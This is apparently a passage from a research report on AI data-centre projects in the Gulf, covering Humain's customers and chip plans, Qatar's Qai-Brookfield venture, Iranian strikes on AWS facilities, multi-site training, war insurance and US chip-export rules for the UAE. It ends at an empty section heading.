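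If Humain owned the chips as well as the buildings, the project would cost $3.8 billion and the shareholders' 30% would be $1.14 billion. Lenders would also have to believe that Humain could rent out the chips at a good price before they aged. Leasing buildings is a much cheaper way to reach a target in gigawatts. But the tenant keeps the chips and controls what runs on them, so a gigawatt leased this way adds less to the kingdom's compute sovereignty than a gigawatt of its own machines.

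Amin aims to list Humain on stock exchanges in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, according to Hancock. Davis sees permanent capital, audited accounts and cheaper debt as advantages of a listing, but points out that public investors would buy in before most of the spending. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, another adviser Hancock quotes, thinks outside investors would also help Humain keep its access to American chips.

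### What the customers have agreed to

Humain's announcements range from systems it describes as live to outlines that commit nobody to a purchase:

| Customer | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | A site of 500 MW or more | Framework agreement, November 2025 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh | Partnership announced, November 2025 |
| Luma AI, a video-generation start-up | 100 MW | Contracted, according to Amin, November 2025 |
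| Nebius, a Dutch cloud company | Up to 50 MW at Oxagon | Preliminary agreement, October 2026 |
| Unnamed American client | 50 MW from June 2027 | Subject to final agreement, October 2026 |
| Adobe | No published size | First software company to move AI work to Humain, September 2026 |

The xAI project is the largest in megawatts. HUMAIN (2025) said the two companies would design, build and operate the data centres together, and that xAI's Grok models would be available across the kingdom. In a second announcement the same day, HUMAIN (2025) named xAI as its partner for a first cluster of about 18,000 GB300 chips. Humain had originally promised those chips for 2026, in a 50 MW data centre, but TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) does not include them among the systems it lists as live in September.

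AWS will deploy and manage the chips in its zone in Riyadh. If all the chips were GB300s, they would draw about 290 MW. As in Abu Dhabi, an American company would run the machines and decide which customers could use them.

The Luma contract comes from a joint venture between Humain, the chip designer AMD and Cisco. Amin said in an interview carried by LexisNexis that Luma had agreed to buy all the capacity of the venture's first data centre.

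At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, the roles are divided among more companies. The state-backed developer Neom leases the land to DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company. EnterpriseAM reports that DataVolt will own and operate the site, which it is developing with Humain. Nebius would install its own Nvidia systems and sell computing time to its customers worldwide, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Humain would have brought in the customer but would own neither the building nor the chips.

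Two of the customers, xAI and Luma, are weaker evidence of demand than they look because Humain has invested in both. Humain's planned venture fund, which may exceed $10 billion, will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or to place staff in the kingdom. A start-up that spends some of Humain's investment on Humain's computing may be a real customer, but the contract does not show that it would have chosen Saudi Arabia on price. Nebius and AWS are better evidence on that question, although Nebius has not yet made a final commitment.

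Amin claims that customers pay about 30% less for computing in Humain's data centres than elsewhere. Cheap electricity alone cannot explain this, because power makes up only about 6% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt data centre at Abu Dhabi's prices. Lower land, construction and financing costs could explain some of the rest, as could a state owner that accepts a low return. The claim is easier to believe for tenants who bring their own chips, because the 30% would then apply to a much smaller bill.

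Humain's agreement with the American government prohibits the training of Chinese frontier models on its machines, but the company does run Chinese open-weight models for customers.

### From 600,000 chips to 27,000

In May 2025 Nvidia planned to supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years. Six months later, Humain announced up to 600,000 over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The next detailed plan, in October 2026, covers about 27,000 chips drawing 84 MW, according to The National:

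| Chips | Power | User | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 B300, the same generation as the GB300 | 14 MW | Humain Cloud | Last quarter of 2026 |
| About 15,000 Vera Rubin | 50 MW | Unnamed American client | June 2027 |
| About 6,000 Vera Rubin | 20 MW | Humain Cloud | July or August 2027 |

The Vera Rubin chips are still subject to final agreements. The other 6,000 chips have a firm plan and amount to 1% of the number Humain had announced eleven months earlier. With the Vera Rubin chips, the total would be 27,000, or 4.5% of that number.

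The comparison is a little unfair to Humain. Vera Rubin chips are much faster than Blackwell chips, and by Bernstein's figures the 27,000 could do as many low-precision calculations as about 80,000 Blackwell chips, or 13% of the original 600,000. AWS and Nebius would bring their own chips, and Humain also uses processors from AMD, Qualcomm and Groq. The 600,000 was also a maximum, and Humain had two years left to reach it. Even so, reaching it would have required installing an average of 200,000 chips a year.

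American export rules may explain part of the shortfall, but Amin said in September 2026 that he saw no obstacle to getting the chips he needed. If he is right, customers and money are tighter limits than chip supply. That would fit his policy of waiting for contracts before building.

Under the plan, Humain itself would control about 12,000 of the 27,000 chips through its cloud, which serves government bodies and companies. That is considerably more than the roughly 4,000 it used to develop Allam, its Arabic language model. It would still be far too few to compete with the leading American developers, and Amin does not claim otherwise. He told Martin that his short-term plan for sovereignty is to run models with published weights, which a foreign developer cannot withdraw once Humain has a copy.

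### Targets and running capacity

Humain is aiming for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centres running in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. That total is almost the same as the UAE's 476 MW, and it includes conventional data centres and those of companies other than Humain. Humain's 2027 target is more than three and a half times the Saudi total.

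Humain has not published how many megawatts it has running. By September 2026 its cloud was using Nvidia B300 systems to serve government and business customers, and a cluster of AMD chips was also running, according to TelecomTV. Both are probably small compared with Humain's targets, since its next Nvidia installation is only 14 MW.

The 2027 target depends mainly on Al Sa'ad, a 24 square kilometre campus in eastern Riyadh with six plots of 1 GW each. Construction began in March 2026, and Humain said that the first phase would deliver 1 GW in 2027. But the company chose a contractor for the campus infrastructure only in September, on terms that bring the contractor in early, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that in October the company was still seeking bids for a 100 MW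 data centre there, with an option for another 100 MW. Epoch AI assumes that a building of this size in Abu Dhabi takes 18 months to complete. At that pace, the Riyadh data centre would open in April 2028 even if work had started on the day of the report.

Adding the 250 MW from MIS and the first 100 MW at Oxagon brings the total to 450 MW, about a quarter of the target, and some of that will probably come online after 2027. Humain may have further unannounced contracts, or it may count land with a grid connection as capacity. But 1.7 GW is not a credible forecast of the data-centre capacity that will be running in 2027.

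Such plans can shrink, as Oxagon's has. In February 2025 Neom and DataVolt agreed on a $5 billion investment and a first phase of 1.5 GW by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The first phase is now 360 MW, 1.5 GW is the capacity of the entire campus, and only 100 MW has a date. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives that date as 2028, while the agreement with Nebius schedules capacity in stages from the last quarter of 2027. Both can be true if the first halls open before the rest.

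The 2030 target is more realistic, because Humain has time to build if it finds customers. It would need to add about 750 MW a year from 2027 to 2030. If every agreement with a published size became a firm contract, xAI, AWS, Luma, Nebius and the unnamed client would together fill about 1 GW, a third of the capacity Humain wants.

Power could also cause delays. The energy ministry has promised Humain 16 GW, more than twice what a 6 GW network would need, and Amin says he is not worried about the grid. But substations must still be built to deliver that power. Al-Kinani (2026) estimates in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* that the kingdom may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030 for its data centres, and lists grid connections and high-voltage substations among the main difficulties. Infra's loan will help with both. Humain must also pay to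 protect its sites, since attacks reached the kingdom during the war with Iran.

### Qai and Brookfield

Qatar started later and chose a private partner from the start. The Qatar Investment Authority, which has about $500 billion, announced its AI company, Qai, on 8 December 2025. The next day Qai and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and selected countries abroad, according to Newsmax's *Brookfield, Qatar Launch $20B AI Infrastructure Joint Venture* (2025).

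Brookfield and Qai are both to supply capital and operating expertise, while the Qatari government supports training and supply chains, according to the joint announcement in Amwal's *إعلان شراكة استراتيجية بقيمة 20 مليار دولار بين بروكفيلد و«قاي»*. Brookfield's share comes from its AI infrastructure fund, which also holds other investors' money. Qai has to share decisions with Brookfield, which answers to its own investors, whereas Abu Dhabi manages outsiders' money through MGX and decides how to use it.

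In return, Qatar can take part in larger projects for less money. The announcement does not specify the ownership split or whether the $20 billion includes debt. If the partners borrowed 70% of it and divided the rest equally, Qai would pay $3 billion and have half the votes. Neither partner could then outvote the other, so control would depend on the agreement's terms for resolving disputes.

The venture plans a large computing centre in Qatar, but the announcement did not include its size or opening date. Its first detailed plan is for a data centre at the Drax power station in northern England. The partners agreed in November 2026 to invest £2.5 billion ($3.4 billion) in the project, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026). The first phase would draw up to 100 MW and could open in the first quarter of 2028. Later phases would take electricity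 directly from the station, which can generate 2.6 GW by burning biomass, mostly wood pellets.

Brookfield estimates that the total investment, including chips, could exceed £20 billion. The £2.5 billion therefore probably pays for buildings and electrical equipment, and would be enough for about 280 MW at $12 million per megawatt. The £20 billion must cover a much larger site, because adding chips alone would not multiply the cost by eight.

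The partners are paying for Drax's existing grid connection, which could save them years because new projects in Britain can wait into the 2030s for one. Jesse Marks of the advisory firm Rihla still calls 100 MW by 2028 ambitious, since regulators or local opposition could delay the work and some of the connection may not be usable for computing. He also thinks the project's finances will depend on signing large cloud and AI customers early. EnterpriseAM's report names none, so Qai is at an earlier stage than Humain, with a site and a source of power but no announced tenant.

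## March to October 2026: attacks on Gulf data centres and the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. These were ordinary cloud sites, not the new AI campuses, but the attacks showed what such strikes do to a Gulf data centre and how long the damage lasts.

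### The damage to AWS

Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain, according to the company's 2 March notice, quoted in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water used to fight fires caused further damage. AWS immediately told customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported.

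AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more data centres. A customer that keeps copies of its systems in two zones should stay online if a fire or power cut disables one. The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The outages affected some banks.

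In Bahrain the first strike impaired one zone, and AWS began advising customers to move their work to other regions. Most did so before April, when damage to a second zone took the whole region offline. At the end of that month, AWS said repairs in both countries would take several more months. It suspended billing in the UAE and told customers there to use remote backups to restore anything they could not reach, according to heise online's *After drone attack*. MongoDB, a database company that runs its service partly on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its customers could not recover data held only in Bahrain.

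In July, satellite images showed damage to two AWS data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles, as Fattah and colleagues reported. AWS's Bahrain region was already offline, so the attack probably caused little further disruption, although it may have destroyed equipment that AWS still hoped to save.

On 15 September, AWS gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Work continued on the other two UAE zones. AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a notice quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The company promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, almost a year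 after the first strike.

The research firm DC Byte said in March that the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres and that operators had rerouted the major workloads, Semafor reported. That was a fair description of the region as a whole, but a few hits disabled all of AWS's capacity in Bahrain. An AI developer can easily keep a copy of its model abroad, since a trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, but in an attack it would lose the chips, which are much harder to replace.

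### Threats to the AI campuses

At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard listed 18 companies, including Microsoft and Google, whose facilities in the region it would consider "legitimate targets", according to Hoffman's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026). G42 was also on the list, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

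In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had already attacked it. The base's air defences may cover the campus, but the base is also one of Iran's main targets. Reuters wrote that the location had not been public, but it could not have stayed secret for long, because a satellite had photographed the unfinished halls by late 2025.

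The United States and Iran signed an agreement to end the war in June, but it collapsed within days and the fighting continued in bursts. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Later that month the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds in the region against giving AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it any "finance, equity, land, and energy", which are most of what the Gulf states contribute to their AI projects.

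Saudi Arabia was under attack from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. On 10 October they struck a passenger terminal at Riyadh's international airport, killing 12 people by the Associated Press's count and 13 by AFP's. The airport closed. On 19 October the organisers of the Future Investment Initiative, an investment conference due to open a week later, postponed it to 2027 (The Straits Times, *Saudi flagship investment conference pushed to 2027 after Houthi attacks*). Banks and private-equity firms had privately told the governor of the PIF that they were worried about safety, according to Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia postpones 'Davos in the Desert' conference amid Houthi attacks* (2026). The timing was bad for Humain, which was then seeking investors for its $2.5 billion data-centre fund.

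Rezaei repeated his threat on CNN at the end of November and predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century" in the United States if Iran carried it out, according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* (Știrile ProTV) reports that about six analysts consulted by CNN thought sustained attacks would seriously harm the Gulf's economies but not America's. The analysts' view is more plausible than his, since most American computing capacity is in the United States and the largest Gulf sites are unfinished.

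### A network in place of one campus

Emirati officials began to review their plans for AI data centres soon after the first strikes. In September, six people familiar with the review described it to Reuters. Support for the individual measures varies:

| Measure under consideration | Sources who described it |
|---|---|
| A network of data centres across the UAE in place of the single 5 GW campus | Four |
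| Drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | Three |
| Underground halls, with the most sensitive data (such as the military's) inside mountains | At least two |
| Blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling | One |

The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is to stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack. The plan would spread out only the other 4 GW. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, roughly 200 km from the present site.

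G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. It neither confirmed nor denied the move to several sites. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. It is also unknown how many sites there would be and who would pay for the air defences. If the armed forces supply them, the cost will probably never appear in the project's budget, like the state's contributions of land and power.

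The experience of AWS suggests that dispersal gives limited protection against attack. Its zones were already separate, which works well against accidents because they seldom happen in two places at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several sites on the same night. Dispersal helps more if there are many sites, they are far apart, and each can keep working without the others.

That independence costs money because each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, as Zanon writes in The National. Perimeter walls and protection for servers would add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre, according to Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels. Epoch AI puts the physical plant of a gigawatt site at $12 billion, so this protection would add $600 million to $840 million. The estimate does not cover interceptors or underground halls. Building data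 centres underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor.

### Training across several sites

Dispersal can also slow training. In a common method called data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the data. In each step, every group calculates an adjustment to every parameter. The groups must average these adjustments before starting the next step, so a slow connection between them leaves expensive chips idle.

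Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each adjustment takes up two bytes. Each site must send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every step. If the calculations take ten seconds and the chips then wait for the exchange to finish, the speed of the link makes a large difference:

| Link between the sites | Time for the exchange | Share of time the chips wait | Yearly cost of waiting, for 1 GW in total |
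|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit a second | 16 seconds | 62% | $5.2 billion |
| 10 terabits a second | 1.6 seconds | 14% | $1.2 billion |
| 100 terabits a second | 0.16 seconds | 1.6% | $130 million |

The last column multiplies the share of waiting time by Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt data centre. Real losses would be lower, because developers can start sending some adjustments while the chips are still calculating others. By comparison, the links inside a single GB300 rack could carry the same 2 terabytes in about 15 milliseconds.

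The fastest link in the table is affordable within one country. A pair of modern optical fibres can carry tens of terabits a second over 200 km, and one cable can hold hundreds of pairs. Laying such a cable would cost far less than leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for 14% of a year.

Distance also adds delay, about one millisecond each way over 200 km. That hardly matters for an exchange that happens once every ten seconds. It would slow training considerably if developers split each layer's calculations between the sites, because the chips sharing a layer exchange results hundreds of times in every pass through the model. At 400 exchanges and two milliseconds per round trip, the delay alone would add 0.8 seconds to every pass, and a training step can contain many passes. Developers therefore keep this work within a rack or a group of neighbouring racks, and send only the averaged adjustments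 over long distances.

Large companies already train models this way. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft connected AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart, so they could work on the same training job. Those sites are more than five times as far apart as the Abu Dhabi campus and the mountains of Fujairah.

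Sites can also exchange adjustments less often. DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, lets each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before combining the results. It matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. At that rate, even the slowest link in the table would leave the chips idle only 0.3% of the time. But the first tests used models with at most 400 million parameters, and the method may not work as well at a trillion.

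Inference suffers much less, because one rack or a few racks can hold a whole model and answer a request without the other sites. Users would not notice the extra 200 km. If one site fails, the others can take over as many of its users as their spare chips allow. The main drawback is security, since every site needs its own copy of the model weights, which gives attackers more chances to steal them.

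The loss of computing performance is therefore a weak objection to dispersal for the UAE. A 500 MW site would still hold about 257,000 GB300 chips, enough for very large training runs without any outside link. Runs that span several sites would depend on cables, which Rezaei has also threatened, but each site could still work alone if the cables were cut.

### Insurance, lenders and tenants

War risk has had its clearest effect on insurance. Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners buy separate cover. Before the war, $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year. By early April it cost $5 million, the insurance broker Aon told Hoffman. The most cover a data-centre developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. Insurers were also excluding larger areas and cancelling policies at short notice, according to Morgan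 Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). Prices may have changed since April, but in October EnterpriseAM still described a sharp increase in insurance costs.

The lower limit probably matters more to lenders than the price. A 100 MW building of the kind Humain plans costs $1.2 billion, of which Humain would borrow $840 million. Before the war, the owner could have insured the whole building for about $3 million a year. In April the owner could have insured only $100 million, equal to 12% of the loan. If a missile destroyed the building, the shareholders would lose everything, and the lenders would lose most of their money unless a government had guaranteed the loan.

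There is less evidence of what lenders have done. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* predicts that oil and gas lenders will give more weight to possible war damage, and that companies and governments will cover what insurance does not. Data-centre lenders have the same reasons to be careful. Such caution would favour state lenders such as Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, which signed its loans to Humain in November, while the region was still at war.

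Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious. Gary Wojtaszek, chief executive of Pure Data Centre Group, said the company had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. In April Pure DC (2026) had said that it remained "deeply committed" to the region and that its sites there were running without interruption.

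Construction has mostly continued. Gok and other analysts knew of no broad halt to work on large AI projects worth more than $100 billion in total, although the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some supplies. Khazna said in September that it saw no drop in customer demand. Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Amazon promised up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028, about a sixth of the 290 MW that its 2025 agreement with Humain could require. The 50 MW may be only a first stage, and Amazon did not link the smaller figure to the war in its announcement.

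### Whether war risk ends the Gulf's case

Aalok Mehta of the American think tank CSIS said the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed American data centres in the Gulf before the war, calls such facilities soft targets that are expensive to defend. On this view, customers who can rent computing time anywhere have little reason to accept that risk.

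The opposing view is that the alternatives have become worse too. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. American projects also wait years for grid connections. A developer that cannot build at home may prefer a risky site in the Gulf to none, especially if a Gulf state pays for it.

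The cost of war risk depends heavily on how likely an attack is. At Aon's April price of 5% a year, war cover for a $38 billion gigawatt site would cost $1.9 billion a year, if insurers were willing to sell that much. This is nearly four times the site's electricity bill in Abu Dhabi and would add more than a fifth to its yearly cost, so cheap power could not make up for it. But a state that carried the risk itself and put the chance of total destruction at 1% a year would have an expected loss of $380 million a year, which adds about 4%. Abu Dhabi can absorb that risk more easily than a private developer with one site and a bank loan.

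So far the war has raised costs and moved more of the risk to Gulf governments, but it has not stopped the projects they had already begun. New foreign tenants are a better test of future demand than those projects, because abandoning a project halfway would waste most of what its owners had spent. Humain's agreements with Nebius and an unnamed American client date from October, the month of the airport attack, but are still preliminary.

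## November 2025 to November 2026: US chip rules for the Gulf

The large AI campuses in the Gulf depend on American chips, but the May 2025 agreement with the UAE did not approve any shipments. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the Commerce Department moved from approving individual purchases to exempting chosen buyers in the UAE from licence requirements. In November 2026, it began to regulate how data centres use chips they already have.

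### The first licences

The US licensed American cloud companies before Gulf companies. Microsoft received a licence in September 2025 for machines it runs itself in the UAE, and G42 and Humain received theirs on 19 November. Each of the two Gulf companies could then buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That many chips would fill 486 racks, draw about 68 MW and, with their network, cost roughly $1.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices. G42's licence covered about a third of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs.

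The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was still discussing them with the two companies. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), terms that came out later bar Humain from letting anyone train Chinese frontier models on its machines, and the licences for the UAE limited remote access from China. The department's statement does not mention investment, and the UAE's promise to pay for matching data centres in the United States comes from the 2025 agreement, not the published licence terms.

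*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) called the sales a core part of "Compute Diplomacy", the use of chip exports as a tool of foreign policy. Licences suit that purpose because officials can write new conditions into each one. But the conditions depend on the buyer continuing to need licences, and G42 soon stopped needing them.

### The UAE's new status

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 in the US export rules to group A:5. The United States uses D:3 and D:4 for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. Group A:5 includes many European countries, South Korea and India. Buyers in A:5 can receive many sensitive goods, including some military items, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces the licence with conditions and record-keeping.

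The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, and for related software and technical information, across the whole UAE. A licence is unnecessary only if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved names. Buyers in other A:5 countries normally need no licence for advanced chips unless they or their parent company are headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Many news reports suggested a broader change for AI chips, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrected them in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*.

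| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX | No, but the Bureau intends to "favorably review" applications | No |
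| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | No | No |

Approval granted to government agencies does not cover the companies they own or their contractors. The entry for G42 names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud, while the American entries cover all subsidiaries. Khazna, G42's data-centre builder, would therefore probably need its own approval to receive chips, though this matters little as long as it supplies only the building.

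The promise to MGX is a single sentence in the explanatory part of the rule. Exporters would still need a licence for each sale, and the Bureau could refuse one or attach conditions. Gulf buyers have reason to be cautious about such promises, because most of them already had a presumption of approval under the October 2023 rule, but officials delayed their applications in 2024. MGX is also mainly an investor, so the promise is useful to it only if it wants to help buy chips for the UAE.

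The rule removed the wait for a licence and any limit on quantity for approved buyers. The Bureau expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which it says will save $950 in paperwork. Industry analysts valued the easier access at billions of dollars, because licences can take months and often arrive late, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Leber and colleagues write that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips, though the 417 MW of data centres under construction in the UAE could hold only roughly 200,000 GB300s.

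Approved buyers still may not use the chips for purposes that American rules restrict separately, such as weapons programmes, or pass them to buyers under American sanctions. Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

### What the United States got in return

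The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the upgrade mainly by the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Journal reported that Emirati officials first lobbied against the war. After Iran attacked the UAE, the country joined the campaign, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for a better export status. The UAE also reaffirmed its 2025 promise of matching investment in American data centres.

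Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati commitments on security and no visible concessions on China or Russia. They argue that the administration gave away control over compute, one of its most valuable assets, and lost much of its ability to see what happens in Emirati data centres. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's help against Iran does not show that it can keep a data centre secure.

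Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that the company will keep the security system it designed with American officials and Microsoft. The system combines physical safeguards against diversion with controls on who can use the machines. G42 has good reasons to keep its word, since its agreement with Microsoft still binds it and its approval expires in April. But the American government cannot directly enforce a promise to Microsoft, so it is weaker than a licence condition.

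### "Become U.S. companies"

The explanatory part of the July rule says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. American export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how the companies could comply. The regulation itself does not include this condition, but ends the approval on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise.

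The companies could try to comply by registering in an American state, which would be cheap and leave the owners in place. This alone would probably not be enough, because the rest of the July rule classes companies by where they have their headquarters. G42 could go further by putting its most sensitive business under a separate American board, or further still by selling a majority stake to American investors, which would change who controls the company.

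Reports differ on what Abu Dhabi will do. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become mostly American-owned, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about such a sale in September. June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to keep the approval without restructuring, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements.

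Park's prediction is more plausible, because renewal requires only an application and the commerce secretary's approval. In a majority sale, Abu Dhabi would lose control of the company at the centre of its AI policy, and the new owners could decide which customers get G42's chips. A sale would make sense only if the administration refused to renew on any other terms.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted in July that no other country in the Middle East has the UAE's status. Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in group D:4, so their companies still need a licence for advanced chips. Humain has one, but officials can revoke it for a particular product or user, and Park warns that it "may be ephemeral". The published approvals of November 2025 did not include Qatar's Qai.

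Humain's licence may already be too small. The company plans 12,000 chips for its own cloud in 2026 and 2027. If one Vera Rubin chip counts as 3.5 Blackwell chips, as Bernstein's figures suggest, those 12,000 equal about 27,000 GB300s, within the limit of 35,000. The 15,000 Vera Rubin chips for its unnamed American client would add more than 52,000, so Humain would need another licence unless the client has its own. The Commerce Department has not published how it calculates equivalents.

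Park mainly attributes the gap between the two countries to defence and compliance. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status it shares only with India. Saudi Arabia and Qatar hold the lower rank of Major Non-NATO Ally. The Bureau also keeps an export-control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. Ties to China explain less, because although Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, Emirati state funds still invest in China too.

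### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

The rule drew an accusation of corruption because Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, had become a business partner of the president's family. The two transactions on record were both with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trumps helped found.

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49% of the company for $500 million through a firm called Aryam Investment 1. In a June 2026 financial disclosure, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale.

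Later in 2025, MGX bought its $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, a stablecoin issued by the Trumps' company World Liberty Financial, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for one dollar. A stablecoin issuer normally keeps customers' dollars in safe assets such as government debt and earns the interest. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million for each year that holders did not redeem their tokens. MGX could have paid Binance in ordinary dollars, in which case World Liberty Financial would not have earned this interest.

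Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its risks to national security. At a House hearing, Democratic Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified at the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or with World Liberty Financial's executives. He called the rule one of the administration's most significant achievements.

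According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Politico article, Commerce Department staff had advised in 2025 against loosening controls on the UAE because doing so could help China obtain American technology, but senior officials, including Kessler, disregarded the warnings. The staff wrote that G42 relied on insecure systems and used Huawei's equipment, which G42 had promised to remove in 2024. The summary may contain other errors, since it names Peng Xiao, who runs G42, as head of Core42.

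None of this proves that the payments bought the rule, since the UAE's part in the war is enough to explain it and a president may overrule staff to reward an ally. But Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, and Emirati officials had taken their request directly to the White House. The president had also received $263 million from a sale to the man who led the lobbying for chips. An ethics rule would normally bar an official in that position from taking part in the decision, whatever the motive. Democrats, who promised to investigate if they won Congress, won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, three months before G42's approval expires.

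### Computing time for Chinese companies

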